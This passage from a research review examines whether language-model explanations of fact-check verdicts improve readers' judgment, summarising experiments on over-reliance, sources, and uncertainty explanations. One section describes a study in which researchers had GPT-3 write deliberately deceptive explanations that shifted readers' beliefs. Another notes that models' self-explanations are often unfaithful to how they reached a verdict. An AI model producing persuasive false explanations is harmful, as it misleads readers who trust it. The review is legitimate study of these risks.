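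A reader who already suspects that Griffith left something out will agree with the verdict "conflicting evidence" without relying on it. By contrast, a reader can follow every verdict of a usually accurate model without using any judgment.

To measure how much readers follow a model's verdicts, researchers need to know what those readers thought beforehand, or what similar readers think without the model. To measure how well readers judge the verdicts, researchers also need some of the verdicts to be wrong. In an experiment described in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received messages from a bot moved their ratings of various statements towards the truth by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.1 points in a control group without the bot. Roughly 0.25 points therefore came from following the bot. But the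 bot was always right, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have followed it when it was wrong.

### Explanations compared with search results

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) included both a control group and wrong verdicts in their study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection of claims that people had written from Wikipedia and meant to fool others. Si, Goyal and colleagues kept only those that took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to settle. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

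There were five groups of 16 people, who saw different things:

- Claim only.
- Passages: the claim and ten paragraphs that a search program had picked from Wikipedia.
- Explanation: the claim and a short paragraph in which GPT-3.5 gave a verdict and its reasons.
- Both sides: two paragraphs by GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim is true and the other that it is false.
- Passages and explanation: the ten paragraphs and the explanation, with citations.

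GPT-3.5 wrote from the same ten paragraphs, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. Without the paragraphs, they were right for 59.5%. The table gives the percentage of claims that readers judged correctly:

| What readers saw | All claims | Claims GPT-3.5 got right | Claims GPT-3.5 got wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59 | 61 | 49 | 10 |
| Passages | 73 | 79 | 54 | 33 |
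| Explanation | 74 | 87 | 35 | 22 |
| Both sides | about 69 | 73 | 56 | 29 |
| Passages and explanation | about 77 | 87 | 43 | 30 |

The gap is the percentage of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts that readers agreed with, minus the percentage of its wrong verdicts that they agreed with. A reader who agrees with every verdict scores 0, and one who agrees with all the correct verdicts and none of the wrong ones scores 100. The overall figures for the last two groups are estimates from the columns beside them.

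Readers were about as accurate with explanations as with passages, but much faster, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53. In an hour, a reader would judge about 44 claims correctly with explanations and 17 with passages. That is a large benefit for someone with a long list of minor claims to check.

However, a reader who copied every verdict would have scored 78%, higher than the 74% scored by people who read the explanations. So 74% is weak evidence that they judged the verdicts well. The gap is more informative. Even readers who saw only the claim had a gap of 10, because GPT-3.5 tended to make mistakes on claims that people also found hard. Explanations raised the gap to 22, and passages raised it to 33.

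### Over-reliance

When GPT-3.5 was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation judged the claim correctly only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Si and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance. Readers most often said they made their decisions because the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

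The 35% figure means that readers agreed with 65% of the wrong verdicts. The explanations account for about 14 percentage points of that agreement, because readers who saw only the claim gave the same wrong answer 51% of the time. Correct explanations had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 26 points, from 61% to 87%.

Assuming that explanations only ever move readers towards the verdict, right explanations corrected about two-thirds of the readers who would otherwise have been wrong (26 of 39), and wrong explanations misled about 29% of those who would otherwise have been right (14 of 49). Readers were therefore more resistant to wrong explanations than one might conclude from the 35% alone. These estimates are rough because each group made only about 70 judgments on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

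In 41% of the cases in which readers rejected a wrong verdict, they did so because they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The claim was true, and GPT-3.5's own explanation said that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave is in the Bronx. One reader wrote that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

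Readers also made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct verdicts, and in 46% of those cases they relied on personal knowledge or a guess. One reader believed a false claim about a music room for well-behaved inmates at Alcatraz because of a vague memory from a tour. Readers' average confidence in their wrong answers was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the explanation gave the wrong verdict, readers who had both the explanation and the passages were right on 43% of claims, compared with 54% for readers who had the passages alone. Those with both who caught the error mostly did so from the passages. Readers with both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they can't simply have skipped the passages. Perhaps the explanation influenced what they looked for, and they read the passages as confirmation.

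The combination had the highest estimated accuracy of the five groups, at 77%, so Si and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it is redundant and inefficient. The difference from passages alone may well be due to chance, but an experiment with 16 people per group can't rule out a modest benefit.

### Whether a better model would solve the problem

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and the results depend heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose that readers' rates stay as they are in the table, and that p is the share of claims for which the model's verdict is right. Then, in per cent:

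accuracy with explanations = 87p + 35(1 − p)

accuracy with passages = 79p + 54(1 − p)

People would be about equally accurate with explanations and with passages if the model were right about 70% of the time. They do better with passages when the model is right less often than that. They would reach about 84% accuracy with explanations and 78% with passages if the model were right 95% of the time.

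The crossover point is very uncertain. It ranges from about 45% to 90% if we move each of the two differences between explanations and passages by one standard error, a measure of how much chance might affect them.

The assumption behind the sum is also doubtful, because the claims that get wrong explanations tend to be harder. Readers with passages never saw GPT-3.5's verdicts, yet they were right on 79% of the claims it got right and 54% of those it got wrong. A better model would get some of the hard claims right, and readers given its right explanations might then not reach 87%. Its remaining errors might be on the hardest claims, where readers might do worse than 35%.

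For the same reason, the 78% for passages can't be correct if the claims stay the same. Readers who see only passages don't see the model's output, so a better model would leave their accuracy at 73%. The formula raises it only because it treats the model's extra correct verdicts as a sign that the claims are easier.

Even after these corrections, the case for explanations from a good model is strong if the measure is readers' average accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time and readers accept 87% of its right verdicts, their accuracy would be about 83% even if they accepted every wrong one. At the rates in the table, a reader of 100 explanations would wrongly reject about twelve verdicts and wrongly accept about three. A reader who accepted every verdict would be right 95% of the time.

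But those three errors would also be harder to spot. Readers of GPT-3.5's explanations mostly caught it contradicting itself, and a better model probably does so less often. Developers are also likely to fix blatant mistakes first, so the errors that remain may be in explanations that look right.

GPT-3.5's verdict was right 80% of the time when the ten passages contained everything needed to settle a claim, and 68% of the time when something was missing. Better writing would not fix this, because an explanation can be perfectly consistent and still lack a fact that the search missed, such as the 2018 rise in emissions in the earlier example.

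People who rely on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity on the social network X between February and September 2025. If a widely read explanation is wrong, thousands of readers may form the same false belief, whereas people who search for themselves would probably make more varied mistakes. Average accuracy per reader doesn't measure this overlap in mistakes.

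### Arguments for and against

Si and colleagues tried to make readers think by showing them explanations that argued both sides of a claim. Compared with one-sided explanations, these raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that GPT-3.5 had judged wrongly, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it had judged correctly. If these rates held for other models, two-sided explanations would make readers more accurate overall only if the model was right less than 60% of the time.

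Part of the problem is that GPT-3.5 could write good arguments for false claims. One such claim was that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees to four World Series titles and ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The paragraph supporting the claim repeated that he ranks third. The paragraph refuting it gave the same number of wins but ranked him fifth, which is correct. Both cited Wikipedia. A careful reader could see that the ranks differed but, without the source, couldn't tell which was right.

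In 42% of cases, readers chose the side that seemed stronger. One reader thought the supporting side was "trying too hard to make the claim true". In another 27%, both paragraphs supported the same answer, because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side. When arguing against the Neptune claim, it said that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had visited, and that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A stronger model would produce fewer arguments this bad, so readers would lose some of the clues that helped them.

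More recently, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation, using problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam instead of claims. The participants were high school graduates, who would understand the language of an explanation but could rarely solve the problem. Each saw eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

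Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw either R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. "False trust" in the table is the study's main measure, the share of the answers readers accepted that were wrong. All figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

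| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6 | 47.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16 | 43.9 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15 | 43.6 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21 | 41.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 21 | 40.9 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, compared with showing the answer alone. The full reasoning widened it as much as arguments for and against did, and both groups had an overall accuracy of 60.4%, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. Summaries also went with more acceptance of right answers and less of wrong ones. On the study's measure of false trust, the bare answer was the worst of the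 five conditions. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. That matters if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as it might be with a medical claim. But each figure in the first two columns rests on about 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce the roughly seven-point difference between 54.2% and 46.9%. The pattern does match Si and colleagues' results, where showing both sides also made readers agree less with both right and wrong verdicts, and raised the gap from 22 to 29.

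Readers' ratings of helpfulness would have ranked the explanations differently. They found the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, with 83% of responses favourable, although it came from a different model that had no part in the answer. R1's actual reasoning came last, at 57%. When readers found the reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer more often than when they didn't (87% against 36% of the time) but judged it correctly less often (56% against 67%).

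Studies that rely on readers' approval call for caution, because people can approve of an explanation without it improving their judgment. In *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, a language model wrote 1,614 notes on posts on X, and users rated them alongside notes by people. The platform's system selects notes that users with different viewpoints agree on. This is a sensible safeguard against partisan notes, but it doesn't measure whether a note improves readers' judgment of the post.

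Some studies use debates instead of two separate paragraphs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds, and a human judge can question either of them. The study compares this with a single GPT-4o adviser that argues for an assigned side. Judges record their answer and confidence before and after, so the researchers can tell whether a judge followed the AI or already agreed with it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a similar format, in which debaters are not allowed to concede.

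As their titles indicate, both studies support debate for human judges. In the Torre case, a second round would let the refuting side quote the sentence that gives the rank as fifth, which wasn't possible with the separate paragraphs in Si and colleagues' experiment. But the other side would also get another chance to defend "third", and debaters in the 2026 study are told that winning is the main objective.

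### What the reasons add to the label

A reader who accepts a wrong verdict may be following the label and ignoring the explanation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of a label alone with that of a label and an explanation. They had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then receive feedback from an AI system, after which they could change their rating. About half saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and the rest also saw an explanation.

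Around half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. The researchers had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines and "This is FALSE because..." for true ones, then selected the better explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes an example about the false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on 2 April. The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with a stop in Raleigh.

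The regression results in the 2025 paper imply these average ratings after the feedback:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the change in belief came from the label. Adding an explanation to a right label moved beliefs about 0.1 points in the right direction, while adding one to a wrong label moved them 0.25 points in the wrong direction, enough to make people believe the false headlines slightly more than the true ones.

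Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones because they changed people's ratings more. This comparison is less convincing, because someone who already doubts a false headline and rates it 2 on the 1-to-5 scale can move down by only one point after an honest explanation, but up by three after a deceptive one. Honest explanations may have changed ratings less simply because more people were already right.

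Readers' belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. An explanation is invalid if the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. The bus tour explanation seems to be invalid, since the tour is a different event from the one in the headline. For true headlines, invalid explanations misled readers about as much as valid ones. This suggests that readers might well accept the earlier explanation about the library, which used an irrelevant renovation to cast doubt on a true opening date.

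People who did well on a test of careful thinking weren't noticeably better at resisting deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they were overconfident.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in everyday use, because ordinary fact-checking tools aren't deliberately wrong half the time. The extra effect of explanations also didn't appear clearly when 610 other people judged trivia instead of headlines. But an unintentional error, such as misreading the 2018 rise in emissions as a fall, can produce much the same text as a deliberate deception.

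### Fact-checks of news headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested fact-checks that ChatGPT wrote without being told to deceive anyone. All 2,159 American participants saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group judged whether each headline was accurate, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some always saw ChatGPT's, some could click to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by a person.

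The measure was discernment:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 points when people had to see them, though this change could be due to chance. They had almost no effect when people could choose whether to see them. Human-written fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 without a search engine, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But it called only 3 of the 20 true headlines true, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%. The human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, but ChatGPT rarely gave readers a reason to believe them.

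When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, readers' belief in it fell by about 13 points. Belief in a false headline rose by 9 points when ChatGPT expressed uncertainty about it. Readers may have taken "It is possible that..." as mild support. The first effect is based on only four headlines and the second on only two, so the particular stories may matter a lot. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, it had no significant effect on belief, perhaps because many people already doubted those headlines.

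The comparison with human fact-checks doesn't isolate the effect of having a human rather than a model write them. The human fact-checks always gave a definite verdict and mentioned whether the publisher was trustworthy, and the researchers collected the data on them a year later. A model that gave the same information might have worked just as well.

In the optional group, people who chose to see a fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false than people who chose not to see one. DeVerna and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the fact-check increased belief. People may have clicked mostly on headlines they already believed, then ignored the answer.

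*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used a much newer model, GPT-5.1, with web search. Across two studies, 705 people rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbots used either left-leaning or right-leaning news sources. They first gave a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, then their reasons and sources. Between 80% and 91% of the verdicts were right, depending on the study, the chatbot and the kind of headline.

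| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, "true" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, "false" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, "false" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, "true" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, "unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a headline was true, the chatbot's wrong verdicts changed people's trust in it about as much as its right ones did, which is a sign of poor judgment. People resisted wrong verdicts more when the headline was false. In the first study, calling a false headline true raised trust by only 58% as much as calling it false lowered it, and in the second study the figure was 32%. Disagreeing with the chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first study only, trust in correctly labelled true headlines rose somewhat less when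 both the headline and the chatbot were politically distant from the reader.

The label "unverifiable" usually lowered trust in this study, whereas uncertain answers from ChatGPT had increased belief in false headlines in the earlier experiment. The wording may explain the difference, because readers may take a flat "unverifiable" as a warning but a paragraph about what is possible as encouragement to believe the claim.

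The newer chatbots helped on average largely because they were right much more often, especially about true headlines. They may be less accurate on claims that nobody has checked yet, because in this test they could sometimes look up the published verdict. The false headlines all came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the researchers told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible.

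The studies also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from rating them a second time, as the control group in the 2025 bot experiment suggests. Because every participant saw the verdict and the reasons together, it is unclear how many would have changed their minds after seeing only the verdict.

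## What helps readers check an explanation

A reader who has only a wrong explanation has little to check it against. In Si and colleagues' study, some participants caught GPT-3.5's errors because an explanation contradicted itself, and others because they also had the passages. Newer experiments have tested both kinds of help with more people, and have also tested explanations of why the model is unsure.

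### Links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Sources sometimes helped people notice the error. One question was how many grains of rice are on the last square of a Go board if each square holds twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources.

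The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, helped by an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. (About 48% does.)

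The table gives the percentage of Theta's answers that people agreed with. As before, the gap is the percentage for right answers minus the percentage for wrong ones.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −5 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3 |

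The gap is negative in the first two rows because these were questions on which the wrong answer sounds more likely.

Explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 5. Kim and colleagues correctly describe this as a rise in over-reliance, but because acceptance of right answers rose more, explanations may also have helped people tell the two apart a little. Links helped much more, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

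Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the system is right. The explanation gained 6.5 points of accuracy when Theta was right and lost 8.7 when it was wrong. If p is the share of right answers, the two effects balance when:

6.5p = 8.7(1 − p)

This gives p of about 57%. Most current systems are probably right more often than that on ordinary questions, which favours showing both. However, the rates may differ for a better model, as with Si and colleagues' figures.

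Participants opened links in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Part of the links' effect must therefore have come from their presence alone. Several participants wrote that links made an answer more credible or that missing links were a red flag. Trusting links without opening them is risky because language models sometimes invent sources, though the links in this experiment were all real and mostly accurate.

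When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Even those who opened links accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. The links may account for only part of the difference, because careful people may open more of them.

The way the researchers added the links may have made checking harder. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, but the links came from a separate search system, Perplexity, and were listed at the end. A reader who doubted one figure had to search up to three web pages for it. Citations attached to individual sentences, like those in Xing and colleagues' test, would at least have narrowed the search.

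### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction. On the Brazil question, Theta wrongly answered "yes", but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half.

People accepted about 73% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation, and 69.7% of those whose explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of adding an explanation, but people still accepted most of these wrong answers.

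There were only three such explanations, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. The contradictions occurred naturally in ChatGPT's output, so there was no consistent version of the same explanation to compare. Noticing that 213 is about half of 430 is also easier than noticing that two technical statements several paragraphs apart contradict each other.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This seems worth trying, but it would miss errors in consistent explanations, such as the earlier explanation of Griffith's claim, which included a false statement that emissions fell.

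### Evidence on the same page

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking sites. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and a percentage for the model's certainty. Four of the verdicts were right and four were wrong. People could click on two boxes on the same screen to see the excerpts that the model had used.

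Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. About a third of them saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. All the figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points:

| Explanation of | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | Gap | People who opened all the evidence |
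|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 76 | 39 | 37 | 57 |
| The uncertainty | 71 | 32 | 39 | 55 |
| Nothing | 73 | 36 | 37 | 83 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the predictions. Sun's thesis, which reprints the published version of the study, adds a test for the wrong predictions alone, and that difference was not significant either (p = 0.307). Readers still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare restatement, at 3.9 and 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.3. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study also gave their best ratings to explanations that did not lead to the best judgments.

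People said they used the evidence most, basing 67.8% of their decisions at least partly on it, compared with 51.8% on the explanation and 20.3% on their own knowledge. Only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence. Those who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, though they reported using it about as often as those without one. Perhaps they needed only one document to confirm the explanation.

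Readers who stop early can miss errors. One claim was that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain who didn't wear a rainbow armband at the Euro 2020 football tournament. The model's verdict was "true". Its explanation quotes the second document, which states that Ronaldo "was among many other captains who wore normal armbands", but presents this as confirmation when it refutes the claim. A careful reader could find the error without opening either document, and one participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

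The certainty score was a distraction. People used 63% of the predictions that had a score above 50% and 47% of those with a lower one. In this experiment the score was no guide to accuracy, because the researchers had chosen two right and two wrong predictions at each level. (Different claims had different scores, so something else about the claims may explain part of the difference.)

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully. Their design can't establish this, because every participant had that access. A comparison group without the evidence would have shown how much it helped. Similarly, Sun acknowledges that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

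The evidence also happened to include an excerpt that plainly pointed to the right verdict in all four cases where the model was wrong. For instance, the model judged it true that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, but the first document includes the words "Yes, but not all tea bags." Real searches often miss the decisive document, and then opening every box wouldn't reveal the error.

Someone might also choose to do more research out of caution while believing the verdict, so the choice doesn't show that they spotted an error. The researchers had originally asked whether each claim was true or false, but people in a small trial read the evidence and ignored the AI. The new question and the time limit drew attention back to the AI's output, which suited the study but makes it harder to tell how people would behave if they just wanted to know whether a claim was true.

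The researchers had also edited the explanations to make them equally long for each claim, give them the same structure and add quotations or certainty percentages that the model had left out. Unedited explanations might have been harder to use.

Finally, the screen didn't show where the evidence came from. The researchers didn't want participants to judge it by a familiar name, and told them to assume it was reasonably reliable. Many participants objected. Some tried to guess the source from the writing style, and some trusted a document more because it contained statistics. Statistics are a poor test of reliability, since a false claim can easily include them.

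### Explaining the model's uncertainty

The uncertainty explanations came from a method called CLUE, which Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*. Its purpose is to replace a bare "70% certain" with the parts of the evidence that make the model more or less sure. It works in four steps:

1. A program measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels "supports", "refutes" and "neutral".
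2. It uses the model's attention weights to find pairs of phrases that the model seems to connect, either between the claim and a document or between two documents.
3. Another language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The first model receives the three most important pairs, gives its verdict and explains how each pair affects its certainty.

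The measure in the first step is entropy:

uncertainty = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

The three values of p are the probabilities of the labels. If they are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the uncertainty is about 0.39. If they are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, it is about 1.01, close to the maximum of 1.10. The certainty scores in the 2026 experiment also came from entropy, so a reader could easily misread a certainty of 31% as a 31% chance that the verdict is right.

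For Griffith's claim, the result might look like this, in the author's own words:

> The fall from 7,371 to 6,472.3 million metric tons agrees with "reducing greenhouse emissions", which makes me more certain that the evidence supports the claim. The 3.4% rise in 2018 disagrees with "succeeded in reducing", which makes me less certain.

A reader learns from this which two figures to look up, and a percentage can't provide that. But it may not be an accurate account of the model's uncertainty. Attention weights are an unreliable guide to what influences a model, and GPT-4o's opinion on whether two phrases conflict may differ from that of the model whose uncertainty the text describes. (An open model can do the labelling instead, with a small loss of quality.)

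Sun and colleagues tested faithfulness with a version of the random-word test, measuring the correlation between how much an inserted word changes the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentions the word. Across three models and two collections of claims, a plain prompt scored between −0.13 and −0.03, and CLUE scored between 0.005 and 0.089. A second version of CLUE, which forces the model to attend mainly to the chosen phrases while it writes, scored between 0.02 and 0.10.

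The correlation improves consistently, but only from below zero to barely above it. Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation. Zaman and Srivastava found that seven metrics, including a random-word test, often did no better than guessing. The explanations also didn't follow their instructions closely, covering at most 44% of the phrase pairs in the prompt.

The human ratings do not show the clear overall preference for CLUE that Sun and colleagues see in them. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, and put one by CLUE first for overall quality 68% of the time. Two of the three explanations came from versions of CLUE, so random ranking would have put one of them first 67% of the time. CLUE did somewhat better than chance on helpfulness (73%) and on avoiding redundant information (76%).

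Sun's thesis prints the full materials from the 2026 experiment, and they suggest why explanations of uncertainty didn't help readers more. Each explanation gives three reasons. For the model's four wrong verdicts, eleven of the twelve reasons counted against the verdict. For example, the model judged the tea bag claim "true" with 73% certainty, but all three reasons given lowered its certainty that the claim was true.

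Readers still used 32% of these verdicts, compared with 36% in the group with no explanation. Some people found the uncertainty explanations confusing, and one called them "very contradictory". Readers may not have known whether to believe the verdict, the percentage or the reasons.

A developer could have the tool withhold any verdict that most of its own reasons count against. This would have caught all four errors here, but also withheld at least one correct verdict. The model correctly rated as false the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, but two of its three reasons counted against that verdict.

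CLUE also explains only uncertainty that comes from agreement and conflict between texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also be unsure because evidence is missing or it lacks background knowledge. If a search missed the 2018 emissions figure, the remaining phrases would all agree, and the explanation would give readers a reason to be more confident when the missing evidence should make them less confident.

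### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

Kim and colleagues warn that explanations increase over-reliance, but Warren and colleagues write that explanations don't necessarily do so when people have the evidence. The most obvious difference between the studies is how people reached that evidence. Nearly everyone opened it when it was in a box on the same page, while most people never followed a link to another site. Warren and colleagues add that their explanations referred to particular passages, which showed readers what to check, and that fact-checking may feel more serious than answering trivia. They doubt the last reason, because in another experiment people opened only about 7% of links even on health questions.

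The choice participants faced probably matters as much. Kim and colleagues' participants had to answer a hard question, and those who didn't know the answer had little besides Theta to rely on. Warren and colleagues' participants could always decline to decide. This difference alone could explain why people accepted 68% to 83% of the wrong answers in the first experiment and used only 32% to 39% of the wrong predictions in the second.

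The effect of explanations may be the same in both experiments. In the 2026 experiment, people who saw an explanation of the verdict used 4 percentage points more of the wrong predictions than people who saw none. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points without links and 9 points with them. The 2026 experiment had only about 276 judgments of wrong predictions per group, so chance could move its result by roughly 8 points in either direction. That result is compatible with no effect and with either increase in the 2025 experiment.

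Participants in Si and colleagues' study had the passages on the page too, yet they did worse on GPT-3.5's errors when they were also shown an explanation. Putting evidence next to a verdict clearly gets people to open it, but there is much less proof that it protects them from a persuasive explanation.

### What professional fact-checkers ask for

People who check claims for a living already expect to verify an AI system's sources. An American journalist interviewed for *Show Me the Work* told Warren and colleagues that she would click through to every source to make sure it said what the AI claimed. In the experiment that included links, most participants never opened one.

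Fact-checkers are also choosier than automated systems about what counts as evidence. They look for primary sources such as court documents, official statistics and original recordings. One Ukrainian journalist avoids citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". Fact-checkers ask whether a dataset covers the right period and whether anyone has criticised its methods, and they weigh sources against one another. Automated systems mostly rely on news articles, Wikipedia or finished fact-checks, and often assess each document separately. The 2026 experiment hid the sources, which these professionals would probably look for first.

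They also want to know how the tool searched, in terms a journalist would use. The American journalist imagined being told that the tool had gone through all of someone's tweets from the past 12 months and narrowed them down with certain keywords. One real tool had instead linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she appreciated but couldn't follow.

To show readers how it searched for evidence, a program can record its search terms, the pages it opened and the ones it discarded, without asking a language model to recall them. This log would be faithful to the search, but it wouldn't show how the model then weighed the evidence. It would have to be a real log, unlike the list of documents that "could not be accessed" in Truong and Tian's system.

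When the documents don't settle a claim, fact-checkers call officials or academics, so it helps them to know what information is missing. A tool that returns only "not enough evidence" leaves them to work out what to ask. Some also think missing information is worth reporting ("the lack of information is also information", as a Polish fact-checker put it) and publish unresolved cases.

Seven of the ten wanted to know about a tool's origins, especially its training data, which an explanation of a single verdict can't supply. Their reasons were partly practical. A Nigerian journalist had found that most AI tools couldn't understand African accents, and would want to know which languages and regions a new tool's data covered before relying on it.

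| What fact-checkers asked for | What generated explanations usually supply |
|---|---|
| Primary sources and the exact place to look | Citations in some systems, often to news articles or Wikipedia |
| Search terms, sources checked and reasons for choosing them | Usually nothing |
| What information is missing | A label such as "not enough evidence" |
| Reasons for uncertainty | A score or, with CLUE, conflicting phrases |
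| More context for half-true claims | Much the same format for every verdict |
| Who built the tool and what data it learned from | Nothing, though developers may publish this separately |

Nine of the ten interviewees talked about being able to verify an explanation, and only three about whether it reflects how the tool works. Ten interviews are too few to establish what the profession thinks, but these priorities make sense for people who intend to check every source. They can use an explanation as a list of leads even if it doesn't reflect how the tool works, while a reader who won't open any of the sources has to trust that it does.

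These are also requests made in interviews, which did not test whether meeting them leads to better verdicts. Results from studies of the public may not apply to professionals. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations helped lay people identify false information but did not help journalists. A fair test would have fact-checkers use the same tool with and without a search log and a note on missing evidence. Some of the tool's verdicts would be wrong, and the test would measure how many of these the fact-checkers caught and how long they took.
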